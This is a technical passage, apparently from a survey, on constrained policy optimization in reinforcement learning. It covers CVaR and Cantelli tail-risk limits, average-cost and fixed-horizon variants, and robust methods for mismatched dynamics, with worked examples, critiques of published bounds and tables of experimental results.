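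P(Z ≥ d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²) = 25/(25 + 100) = 20%,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. No lower bound based on these two numbers is possible. A policy that costs 12.5 in four episodes out of five and 25 in the fifth has the same mean and standard deviation, and it reaches the limit 20% of the time. With σ still at 5, the mean would have to fall to about 3.2 to guarantee 5%.

A policy can meet a limit on VaR and still have a high CVaR. If 95% of episodes cost 13.9 and the other 5% cost 36.8, the mean and standard deviation are again 15 and 5. This policy just meets the limit on VaR, but its CVaR is 36.8. The formula for a normal distribution would still give a CVaR of 25.3.

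All three tail limits in the example require the mean plus some number of standard deviations to stay within d. That number depends on the tolerated probability:

| Limit | α = 5% | α = 2% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, normal distribution | 1.64 | 2.05 | 3.09 |
| CVaR, normal distribution | 2.06 | 2.42 | 3.37 |
| Cantelli | 4.36 | 7.00 | 31.6 |

A cruder option is to use ordinary CPO with a limit of αd on the mean cost, which is 1.25 in the example. Costs are never negative, so the worst fraction α of episodes cannot average more than μ/α. If CPO met the limit on the mean, the CVaR would therefore stay within 25 for any cost distribution.

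### Trust Region CVaR

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2023), short for *trust region conditional value at risk*, extends CPO to a limit on CVaR. The method, also called TRC, assumes that the discounted cost of an episode is normally distributed. It therefore needs only the mean cost J_C and the mean squared cost J_S, which give the variance J_S − J_C².

A second critic, S, predicts the squared cost. If a step costs C and the remaining steps cost Z′, then

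(C + γZ′)² = C² + 2γCZ′ + γ²Z′².

The one-step error for the new critic is therefore C² + 2γC · V_C(s′) + γ²S(s′) − S(s), and TRC applies GAE to it. For a candidate policy, TRC estimates J_C and J_S with surrogates, combines them into a surrogate for the CVaR, and solves the same linear and quadratic approximation as CPO. If no step meets the limit, it lowers the estimated CVaR as far as the trust region allows.

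TRC's surrogate for the squared cost has a flaw that CPO's surrogate lacks. Suppose every episode begins with an unavoidable cost of 10, and the policy then takes a risky action with probability 0.1 that costs another 10. Without discounting, the mean cost is 11, the mean squared cost is 130 and the variance is 9. If the probability of the risky action rises to 0.11, the mean squared cost rises to 133 and the variance to 9.79. But TRC's surrogate counts the later cost as 10² = 100, ignoring the earlier cost, so it predicts a mean squared cost of 131 and a variance of 7.79. At the risk level in Kim and Oh's experiments, which limit the mean plus 1.65 standard deviations, the true tail measure rises from 15.9 to 16.3, while TRC predicts a fall to 15.7.

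The missing amount, 2 · 10 · 10 · 0.01 = 2, comes from the product of the early cost and the extra later cost. It shrinks only in proportion to the step, so the surrogate is not correct to first order, and a smaller trust region does not correct the predicted direction. Kim and Oh's worst-case bound covers the missing amount with a term proportional to the largest total variation in any state, but they drop that term from the practical update because it would make the steps too small. Another part of the bound divides by the new policy's standard deviation, so the bound grows without limit as the policy's cost becomes predictable.

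Despite this flaw, TRC did well in experiments. Kim and Oh trained three Safety Gym robots to reach goals among eight danger zones, with five seeds each. The four-legged Doggo had a pretrained controller for walking. They set α to 12.5% and limited the CVaR to a violation rate of 0.025 per step:

| Robot | TRC mean | TRC CVaR | CPO mean | CPO CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
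| Car | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Doggo | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.056 |

CPO's average violation rate was below 0.025 on every robot, but its CVaR was about twice that. Kim and Oh tried CPO with three limits on the mean and reported the best result.

The reported CVaRs come from the same formula that TRC uses in training, which assumes a normal distribution, and the reported figures contradict that assumption. For the point robot, a mean of 0.003 and a CVaR of 0.017 imply a standard deviation of about 0.0085. A normal distribution with those values would have a negative violation rate, which is impossible, in more than a third of episodes. The means are better evidence, because a mean of 0.003 limits the true CVaR at 12.5% to 0.003/0.125 = 0.024, whatever the distribution.

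Kim and Oh also trained policies in a simulation of Jackal, a wheeled robot, then ran them on the real robot without further training. The TRC policy hit no obstacles in ten episodes and earned a reward of 12.5. The CPO policy hit an obstacle in four of ten episodes and earned 3.2. A worst-case soft actor-critic, which limits CVaR with a Lagrangian method, also had no collisions, but its reward was −0.6 because the robot hardly moved. Ten episodes without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%.

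### Reusing old experience

TRC discards each batch after one update. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, store earlier experience in a buffer and reweight it by the ratio between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected it. The states still come from older policies, so the method shrinks its trust region when the current policy has moved away from the buffer. If K is the KL divergence between the two, the radius for the next step is

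δ + K/2 − √(K · (δ + K/4)).

With K = 0, the full radius δ remains. When K equals δ, only about 38% of it is left.

The bound for squared costs is proportional to a product of two distances between policies, which would make the surrogate correct to first order. However, the proof leaves out the update's effect on later costs, so the bound fails for small steps in the example with two costs of 10.

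The experiments included a control with α = 100%, which counts all episodes instead of only the worst ones and so turns the method into an off-policy CPO with a limit on the mean. Compared with this version, the CVaR limit reduced violations during training on the half-cheetah and on the goal tasks for the point robot and the car. The two versions had similar numbers of violations on a two-legged walker and Doggo. The version with a limit on the mean scored better on the half-cheetah, so the tail limit made that task harder to learn.

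Kim and Oh chose a risk level of 12.5% because, for a normal distribution, a CVaR limit at that level requires the same margin as a 5% limit on the probability of exceeding d. At this level, TRC would therefore accept the policy in the worked example, whose tail measure would be about 23.2.

### Critics that predict a distribution

A *distributional critic* predicts both the average of future costs and how widely they vary. One common design has many outputs, each trained to predict a different quantile, such as the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. The critic can then represent a skewed distribution or one with two peaks.

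*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* uses such critics in a method called SDAC. Averaging the critics' outputs gives the mean cost, and averaging the squared outputs gives the mean squared cost. Like TRC, SDAC limits the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it does not use the rest of the predicted distribution's shape. Kim, Lee and Oh avoided limiting the CVaR directly because the extra variable this requires had destabilized training in earlier experiments.

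They call their limit a "mean-std" constraint and acknowledge that it is not a *coherent* measure of risk. One requirement of coherence is that if one policy never costs more than another, its measured risk must not be higher. Suppose policy A always costs 10, and policy B costs 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. B has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations is 15.2 for B and 10 for A. A limit of 12 would accept A and reject B, although B never costs more. Cantelli's condition has the same defect.

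On four Safety Gym tasks, SDAC with α = 25% met the limit and had on average 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. Kim, Lee and Oh attribute its advantage over off-policy TRC to the distributional critics. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the critics' effect.

Distributional critics can also help enforce a limit on the mean cost. *Distributional Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Supply Chain Optimization* (Sabal Bermúdez, del Rio Chanona and Tsay, 2023) presents Distributional Constrained Policy Optimization (DCPO) and applies it to a simulated supply chain, where the agent orders stock at each stage. The cost is the number of times the agent breaches production and inventory limits, and up to 15 breaches are allowed. DCPO multiplies both the measured cost and the cost limit by a factor that depends on the critic's confidence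 that the policy is over or under the cost limit.

With DCPO's settings, the exact value of this confidence usually matters little. When the policy is over its limit, the cost gap is multiplied by 1 plus 100 times the estimated probability of being over it. Even a probability of one half makes the gap 51 times as large, which will usually force a recovery step. When the policy is under its limit, any confidence above 0.15% gives the same factor of 0.85, so each update can use at most 85% of the remaining margin. DCPO is therefore close to a simple rule that approaches the limit gradually and takes a full recovery step once over it.

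The rule worked well on this task. Over ten runs, the trained policies had these averages and standard deviations, with costs as multiples of the limit and returns as multiples of DCPO's:

| Method | Cost | Standard deviation of cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.49 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| CPO | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.50 |
| DCPO | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

Sauté TRPO adds the remaining cost budget to the state and penalizes the agent heavily once it has used up the budget. In a separate comparison, distributional critics without the change to the cost gap learned faster at first but ended with about the same cost and return as CPO. The change to the gap therefore seems to have lowered the cost. DCPO still exceeded the limit in some episodes, as expected, because it limits the mean cost.

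### Canary

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* by Tangri and Calliess avoids assuming a normal distribution. Its algorithm, Canary, rearranges Cantelli's inequality into the condition

B(π) = (1/α − 1) · σ² − (d − μ)² ≤ 0.

If a policy meets the constraint and its mean cost is below d, its cost exceeds d with probability at most α. In the worked example, B = 19 · 25 − 100 = 375, so the policy does not meet the constraint. ASCPO applies the same inequality to the highest cost of a step, but its margin changes with the units of cost. Here both terms of B are squared costs, so the choice of units does not affect whether a policy meets the constraint.

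Canary also requires μ ≤ d, because squaring d − μ removes its sign. Without this requirement, a policy with a mean of 47 and a standard deviation of 5 would pass with B = 475 − 484 = −9, although its mean is 22 over the limit.

To predict σ² for a new policy, Canary needs the squared cost of an episode as a sum over steps. It adds two variables to the state, the discounted cost so far, yₜ, and the current discount weight, γᵗ. The square of the total is then

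Z² = Σₜ γᵗ · (γᵗCₜ² + 2yₜCₜ).

The second term pairs each cost with all the costs before it. In the example where TRC goes wrong, the risky action now adds 10² + 2 · 10 · 10 = 300 to the squared cost, so raising its probability by 0.01 adds 3, which is the correct change. The added variables therefore make the surrogate correct to first order, like CPO's.

The rest of the update follows CPO. Canary estimates the new policy's mean cost and mean squared cost with one surrogate each, substitutes the estimates into B, and linearizes the result. The problem then has two linear limits, one on B and one on the mean cost, and can be solved in closed form.

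Tangri and Calliess extended CPO's worst-case bound to this update:

B(π′) ≤ √(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ)² · [(1/α − 1) · ε₂ + 2d · ε_C + (2ε_C/α) · (μ + ε_C/(1 − γ))].

Here ε₂ is the counterpart of ε_C for squared cost, and μ is the current policy's mean cost. The factor in front is the same as CPO's, and dividing by a small α makes the bound looser still. The experiments used undiscounted costs, for which the bound is infinite. Tangri and Calliess state that the bound also leaves out errors in estimating the advantages and the cost moments.

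### Three tiers of update

With two limits, an update can fail in two ways, and Canary handles them in order:

1. If no step in the trust region brings the predicted mean down to d, it takes CPO's recovery step on the mean.
2. If some step can do that but none also achieves B ≤ 0, it lowers B as far as possible while keeping the predicted mean at or below d.
3. Otherwise it takes the step that gains the most reward within both limits.

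The mean has to come first because B is misleading when the mean is above the limit. For a policy with a mean of 30, raising the mean further increases (d − μ)² and so lowers B.

### Canary in experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks with a tolerated probability of 2% and 30 seeds per method. In EcoAnt, stronger movements use more of the ant's battery budget of 150. In PointGoal, an agent must reach goals among danger zones, with a cost limit of 100. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid, and each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, which has a limit of 5.5.

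Their version of CPO limited the probability directly by giving each episode over the limit a cost of 1. CVaR-CPO used a trust region and a distributional critic, while CPPO limited CVaR with a Lagrangian method. The results cover the second half of training, and a run counts as safe if at most 2% of its episodes exceeded the limit:

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Safe runs | Reward |
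|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
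| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |

Canary had the lowest share of episodes over the limit on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. All the constrained methods earned little reward on EcoAnt and PointGoal compared with PPO, which ignores cost and earned 1,321 and 69 on these tasks. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO had as many safe runs as Canary and earned more reward, but the difference in reward may be due to chance, because CVaR-CPO's standard error was 2.0.

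On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every run ended with B above zero, so Canary did not satisfy its own constraint and met the 2% limit only because Cantelli's inequality overestimates the tail probability. Some of the lost reward may come from second-tier updates, which ignore reward. Counting the updates in each tier would show whether it does.

The same runs show how badly a normal distribution can fit. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, a normal distribution predicts that fewer than one episode in a million will exceed the limit. The actual shares were 0.2% and 1.1%, and Cantelli's inequality gives upper bounds of 2.6% and 3.8%. On PointGoal, Cantelli's pessimistic bound was much closer to the actual share than the normal formula that TRC relies on.

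### Very small probabilities

Methods that use only the worst episodes have little data when α is small. In a batch of 200 episodes with α = 2%, about four determine the estimated CVaR. Directly counting the episodes over the limit has the same problem. Tangri and Calliess show that the squared relative error of these estimates grows in proportion to 1/α for CVaR and to 1/p for the count, where p is the true probability of exceeding the limit. For Canary, the squared relative error depends on the share of episodes with any cost, which can be close to 100% however small α is. Measurements on IcyLake showed the same pattern.

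Canary's advantage depends on ordinary episodes providing evidence of the tail. The proof assumes that a few extreme costs do not dominate the moments. In the earlier example of rare disasters, every episode has some cost, but almost all of the variance comes from the 2% of episodes that cost 1,000. In a batch without these episodes, the estimated variance is zero, and Canary would detect the danger no better than the other methods.

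Small batches may also have favoured Canary. Each update used between 1,000 and 2,500 steps, compared with at least 50,000 in the original CPO experiments. Larger batches would contain more episodes from the tail and should help CPO and CVaR-CPO most.

A stable estimate is of little use if no worthwhile policy can meet the limit. At α = 0.1%, Cantelli's condition requires the mean cost to be 31.6 standard deviations below the limit. With a mean of 15 and a limit of 25, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.32. Assuming normally distributed costs reduces the margin for CVaR to 3.4 standard deviations, which preserves more reward but is unsafe if the tail is heavier than a normal distribution's. For moderate probabilities and large batches, CVaR-CPO is a reasonable compromise, since it doesn't assume a particular cost distribution and gave up less reward than Canary on all three tasks.

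### Bad luck and bad estimates

A tail limit protects against variation in cost between episodes under one policy, but it doesn't dependably protect against errors in the critic. The margin grows with the standard deviation of the cost, which has no fixed relation to the size of the critic's error. If a robot brushes the same obstacle in every episode, its cost hardly varies, so the margin is close to zero even if the critic's estimate of the cost of moving closer is badly wrong.

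A tail limit also adds a quantity to estimate. With 30 episodes whose costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the measured mean has a standard error of 0.9. Cantelli's condition at 5% adds 4.36 times the measured standard deviation to that mean, which raises the standard error of the total to about 3.0.

Experiments with tail limits confirm that estimation errors still cause violations. Under the same limit, SDAC had fewer violations when its critics learned from longer stretches of recorded cost, which reduces bias. Kim and Oh found more violations when they treated old data as if the current policy had collected them. Doubling the batch from 5,000 to 10,000 steps cut total violations during training from about 45,000 to 28,000.

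The margin can still offset some errors by accident. On the car's button task, SDAC exceeded its limit when the limit applied to the mean, but had the fewest violations and the highest reward of all the methods with a tail limit at α = 25%. A lower limit on the mean might have had the same effect. To guard against critic error deliberately, a designer has to measure it and set the margin accordingly.

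DCPO's confidence factor comes closer to this aim, but its critic learns how much costs vary, so a wide predicted distribution can reflect either uncertainty from limited data or randomness in the task. Sabal Bermúdez and colleagues saw the predicted distributions narrow during training and interpreted this as a drop in the first kind of uncertainty. But a narrow prediction can also be wrong, especially in states the agent has rarely visited. All these estimates also come from the training environment, so a tail limit offers no protection if the real robot's dynamics differ from the simulator's.

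## Average-cost, episodic and uncertain-dynamics versions

CPO's bound assumes that cost is discounted and that the environment behaves the same way in training and in use. Neither assumption suits a warehouse robot that trains in a simulator and then has to keep its average cost low over months of continuous work.

At δ = 0.01, the factor multiplying ε_C in the discounted bound is about 1,400 for γ = 0.99 and 141,000 for γ = 0.999. Part of this growth occurs because the highest possible cost return rises from 100 to 1,000, but the possible violation per step also grows, from 14 · ε_C to 141 · ε_C. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, proved that the per-step bound becomes infinitely loose as γ approaches 1, so it gives no guarantee for a long-run average.

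A lower discount factor γ tightens the bound but gives too little weight to late costs, which count as much as early ones in a long-run average.

### Long-run average cost

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) introduced Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, the average-cost variant of CPO, which limits the average cost per step over an endless run. The method also appears in Agnihotri's thesis.

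Without discounting, the sum of future costs is usually infinite. ACPO therefore replaces the value function with the *bias function*

V̄_C(s) = E[Σₜ (Cₜ − J_C(π))], starting from s₀ = s,

where J_C(π) is now the average cost per step. The bias is the total cost, above or below the long-run average, that results from starting in s.

Suppose a robot moves between a quiet area, which has no cost, and a busy area, which has a cost of 1 per step. Under the current policy it changes area with probability 0.01 at each step, so it spends half its time in each and has an average cost of 0.5. The bias is 25 in the busy area and −25 in the quiet one. Over a long run, the expected total cost is therefore 50 higher if the robot starts in the busy area than if it starts in the quiet one.

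The identity behind the surrogate loses its factor of 1/(1 − γ):

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[Ā_C(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′.

Here Ā_C is the cost advantage computed from the bias function, and d^π′ is the long-run share of time the new policy spends in each state. As in CPO, the surrogate replaces d^π′ with the current policy's distribution. If a new policy leaves the busy area with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, the surrogate predicts a change of 0.5 · (−0.01 · 50) = −0.25, which would lower the average cost from 0.5 to 0.25. The true average is 0.33, because the robot now spends less time in the area where the new policy helps.

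Bounding this error requires a limit on how far the long-run state distribution can shift. The discounted proof obtains one by multiplying the average total variation by γ/(1 − γ). Zhang and Ross instead multiply it by κ − 1, where κ is *Kemeny's constant*. This factor is the average number of steps needed to reach a state drawn at random from the policy's long-run distribution. In the example it is 50, because half the time the target is in the other area, which takes 100 steps to reach. The bound uses the largest κ of any policy.

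ACPO uses a smaller number, σ = 1/√(1 − u), where u is the largest eigenvalue below 1 of the policy's matrix of transition probabilities. Agnihotri and colleagues present this as a tighter bound, but the example contradicts it. Suppose the robot has two actions, "stay" and "switch", and each fails 1% of the time. The current policy always stays, and the new one chooses to switch in about 1% of its steps in the busy area. The average total variation is then 0.0051, u is 0.98 and σ is 7.1:

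| Factor | Largest shift allowed | True shift | Ceiling on new average cost | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 7.1 (ACPO) | 0.036 | 0.167 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| κ − 1 = 50 (Zhang and Ross) | 0.255 | 0.167 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

ACPO's published guarantee is therefore wrong as it stands. With κ − 1 in place of σ, the worst case for a policy that starts within its limit d is

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · (κ − 1) · ε_C.

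At δ = 0.01 this allows a violation of 7.1 · ε_C per step in the example. Unlike the discounted bound, this bound stays finite without a discount factor. But nobody can calculate κ for a walking robot, because it depends on the transition probabilities under every policy. The bound also assumes *ergodicity*, which here means that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other. An ant robot that falls on its back and cannot get up breaks this assumption. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) notes that most work on average rewards with general policies relies on ergodicity.

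### ACPO's update and experiments

ACPO's program uses neither σ nor κ. It solves CPO's update problem with advantages built from the one-step errors

eₜ = Cₜ − Ĵ_C + V̄_C(sₜ₊₁) − V̄_C(sₜ),

where Ĵ_C is the average cost in the batch. It then adds these errors up as GAE does, with γ = 1 and β = 0.95. Cost, limit and surrogate are all averages per step, so the cost gap and the cost gradient have matching units without any conversion. The published dual, however, repeats CPO's mismatched λδ/2.

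ACPO's recovery step mixes in the reward gradient:

x = −√(2δ) · [0.75 · H⁻¹b/√(bᵀH⁻¹b) + 0.25 · H⁻¹g/√(gᵀH⁻¹g)].

The reward term is meant to preserve the return, but because of its minus sign, it moves the policy against the reward gradient. In the two-parameter example, the mixed step lowers cost by 0.95 and reward by 0.85, compared with 1 and 0.8 for CPO's recovery step. Under the linear approximation, the mixed step can never lower cost by more, or reward by less, than CPO's step does. In the experiments, cost weights of 0.75 and 1 performed best, and a weight of 1 is CPO's rule.

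The line search tries up to ten step lengths, each 75% of the one before, and accepts the first that meets the trust region and the cost limit. Taken literally, this rule would reject nearly every recovery step, as would CPO's published pseudocode. ACPO's pseudocode requires "approximate" satisfaction after recovery but does not specify a tolerance.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on the circle and gather tasks and on two traffic tasks. In Grid, the agent controls the lights of a 3-by-3 road network and must not keep any light red for more than five seconds. In Bottleneck, it steers some of the vehicles where traffic merges and must not slow the others for long. They ran each method five times, with δ = 0.0001 and batches of 2,500 steps. On the gather task with the point robot, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than PCPO's. With the ant, it was 41.1%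 and 61.5% higher, and ACPO met the limit. ACPO had more violations on the traffic tasks but did better than the other methods.

These leads may overstate the benefit of the average criterion. CPO and PCPO ran with γ = 0.999, higher than the 0.995 used in the original CPO experiments, and Zhang and Ross note that deep reinforcement learning algorithms typically break down when γ is too close to 1. The "Lagrangian" versions of PPO and average-reward TRPO used one fixed weight per task, so they were fixed-penalty methods.

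### Episodes of fixed length

When a task ends at a known time, the best policy depends on how much time is left. Suppose a robot can reach an apple in five steps by crossing a danger zone. With ten steps left, the apple may be worth the cost, but with three steps left, the robot would incur the cost without reaching the apple. A policy whose only input is the robot's position has to treat both cases the same way.

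*e-COP* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate policy for each time step. Over an episode of T steps, the change in total cost from the old policy to the new one is the sum of the old policy's expected cost advantages at each step, with states and actions drawn from the new policy. Like CPO, e-COP uses states from the old policy instead, but it has no counterpart to CPO's bound on the resulting error.

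The update does without a dual problem and products with H. It works backwards from the last time step to the first, and at each one takes a gradient step on PPO's clipped objective with a penalty for cost. If G is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is

ν · max(0, G) + (ω/2) · [max(0, G + ν/ω)² − ν²/ω²].

The quadratic part begins to act at G = −ν/ω, before the policy reaches its limit. For example, with ν = 10 and ω = 5, it starts 2 below the limit. The multiplier ν changes after each batch, as in a Lagrangian method, and the program raises ω while costs remain too high. The printed loss gives the clipped cost term a minus sign, which would reward higher costs, so an implementation must reverse that sign.

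The tests came from Safety Gym and related benchmarks, with 200 steps per episode and five runs. These are the results for the seven tasks with one limit:

| Task | Limit | CPO reward | CPO cost | e-COP reward | e-COP cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed limit | 20 | 1,465 | 18.5 | 1,653 | 17.3 |
| Point, circle | 10 | 65 | 9.5 | 111 | 9.8 |
| Ant, circle | 10 | 127 | 10.1 | 199 | 9.8 |
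| Point, reach | 25 | 89 | 33.3 | 82 | 24.5 |
| Ant, reach | 25 | 102 | 35.1 | 71 | 24.2 |
| Grid | 75 | 178 | 69.3 | 258 | 71.3 |
| Bottleneck | 50 | 388 | 54.3 | 345 | 49.7 |

e-COP's average cost was within the limit on every task, and on four of the seven it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO's largest violations again came on tasks with obstacles. Some averages are uncertain. For example, the ant's cost on the reach task has a 95% confidence interval of 24.2 ± 8.4.

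The tests don't isolate the effect of time-dependent policies. In a separate comparison on the point robot's circle task, with a limit of 20, e-COP earned a reward of 151 with the damping parameter ω fixed at 5 and 169 when ω could adapt. P3O, which has a similar penalty but no time-dependent policy, earned 162. Adaptive damping may therefore explain more of e-COP's lead than the time-dependent policy does. A simpler design would give a single network the remaining time as an extra input.

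### Dynamics that differ from the simulator

A policy that meets its limit in a simulator can exceed it on a real robot. *Robust* methods guard against this with an *uncertainty set*, a collection of possible dynamics, and require the policy to meet its limit under the worst of them:

max over p in the set of J_C(π, p) ≤ d.

Here p is one complete list of transition probabilities. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extended trust-region updates to this problem with Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO). RCPO's uncertainty set allows the next-state probabilities for each state and action to vary within a fixed distance of the simulator's. In one test, a gambler wins each bet with probability 0.6 in the simulator. A KL radius of 0.1 lets that probability fall to about 0.38, which turns a favourable game into a losing one.

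The worst dynamics for reward and for cost can differ. On a slippery floor a robot may slide into danger, while on a rough one it may only move slowly. The worst case also changes with the policy, which complicates the bound. Let p′ be the worst dynamics for the cost of the new policy. The old policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost under p′, so the rise in worst-case cost is at most the rise under p′, and CPO's bound applies to that. But p′ is unknown until the new policy is, so RCPO uses the worst dynamics for the current policy instead. Written for a cost, its guarantee for a policy that starts within the limit is

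worst-case cost ≤ d + ξ + M/(1 − γ) · (3L + 2γε_C/(1 − γ)) · √(δ/2), where L = √|A|/(1 − γ)².

Here ξ is the error in finding the worst dynamics, |A| is the number of actions, and M is the largest factor by which the share of time the current policy spends in any one state can differ between two models in the set. The term with L accounts for using the wrong worst case. With two actions, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and M = 1, that term alone is 300,000, while the cost return cannot exceed 100. The term is infinite for a robot with continuous actions.

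Each update first uses gradient descent on the transition probabilities to search for the dynamics that are worst for reward, then takes a TRPO step under those dynamics. It then finds the dynamics that are worst for the constraint and projects the policy onto the limit, as in PCPO. The published formulas need two corrections. The paper requires a utility to stay above a threshold, but the final update has the sign for keeping a cost below a threshold. The projection also omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the predicted change, a unit mismatch of the kind found in FSRL and OmniSafe.

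On three small problems, Sun, He and colleagues compared RCPO with PCPO and with a robust method that ignores the constraint. RCPO met the constraint throughout training on the gambler problem, where the other two methods violated it, and only RCPO met it on a frozen lake with slippery ice. All three methods met the constraint on a 40-node chain, but PCPO converged to a worse policy. In a further test that added Gaussian noise to the point robot's gather task, RCPO met the constraint and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO. Random noise is milder than worst-case dynamics, so this test provides little evidence about the guarantee. It also did not include CPO with a stricter limit, the obvious simple alternative.

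*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh et al., 2025) explains why Lagrangian methods lose their guarantee under worst-case dynamics. In an ordinary CMDP, the state-action distributions that policies can produce form a convex set. Under worst-case dynamics they don't, because each policy faces its own worst model, so the best multiplier may not lead to the best policy. This objection applies to the whole problem but not to CPO's dual, which solves only one linear and quadratic update, for which strong duality still holds.

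RNPG also treats the objective as a cost, and minimizes the larger of two numbers: the worst-case objective divided by a constant, and the largest worst-case excess over any limit. Each step lowers whichever is larger, with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the previous one. If the designer knows how far inside its limits the best policy can stay, RNPG finds a feasible policy within ε of the best in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². Without that knowledge, the proof allows a violation of up to ε, and the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε⁴.

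RNPG took 49 to 177 seconds on four small tasks. The method in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) took 290 to 620 seconds at γ = 0.995. It repeats its policy search at many target values of the objective. RNPG's proof assumes a routine that returns the exact worst-case cost of any policy.

Bossens and Nitanda (2025) keep the Lagrangian in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They update the policy and an adversarial model of the dynamics against each other, and report significant gains in robustness tests. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) addresses average costs and uncertain dynamics together.

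### Choosing a version

| Requirement | Suitable version | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total cost, with later costs counting less | CPO | A discount factor that matches the requirement |
| Limit on average cost in continuous work | ACPO, with κ in its bound | Long runs, and no state from which the robot cannot recover |
| Limit on total cost in an episode of known length | e-COP | The episode length and a clock |
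| Limit that must hold if the dynamics change | RCPO or RNPG | A nominal simulator, an uncertainty set and a way to find its worst case |

The uncertainty set is the hardest of these to supply. A set that is too small may exclude the real robot's dynamics, so the guarantee no longer holds, and if the set is too large, there may be no policy that meets the limit. Assuming that the dynamics vary independently at each state and action also makes the set pessimistic, because it then includes floors that are slippery where slipping does the most harm. Ganguly and colleagues note that without some assumption of this kind, finding the worst case is computationally intractable in general.

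If only friction is uncertain, a designer can instead build five simulators with different friction values and give CPO a cost limit for each. CPO's dual already handles several limits, and a policy that meets all five meets the worst-case limit over those five friction values. Each update needs a batch from each simulator, and the trust region has to hold on the states visited in every simulator.
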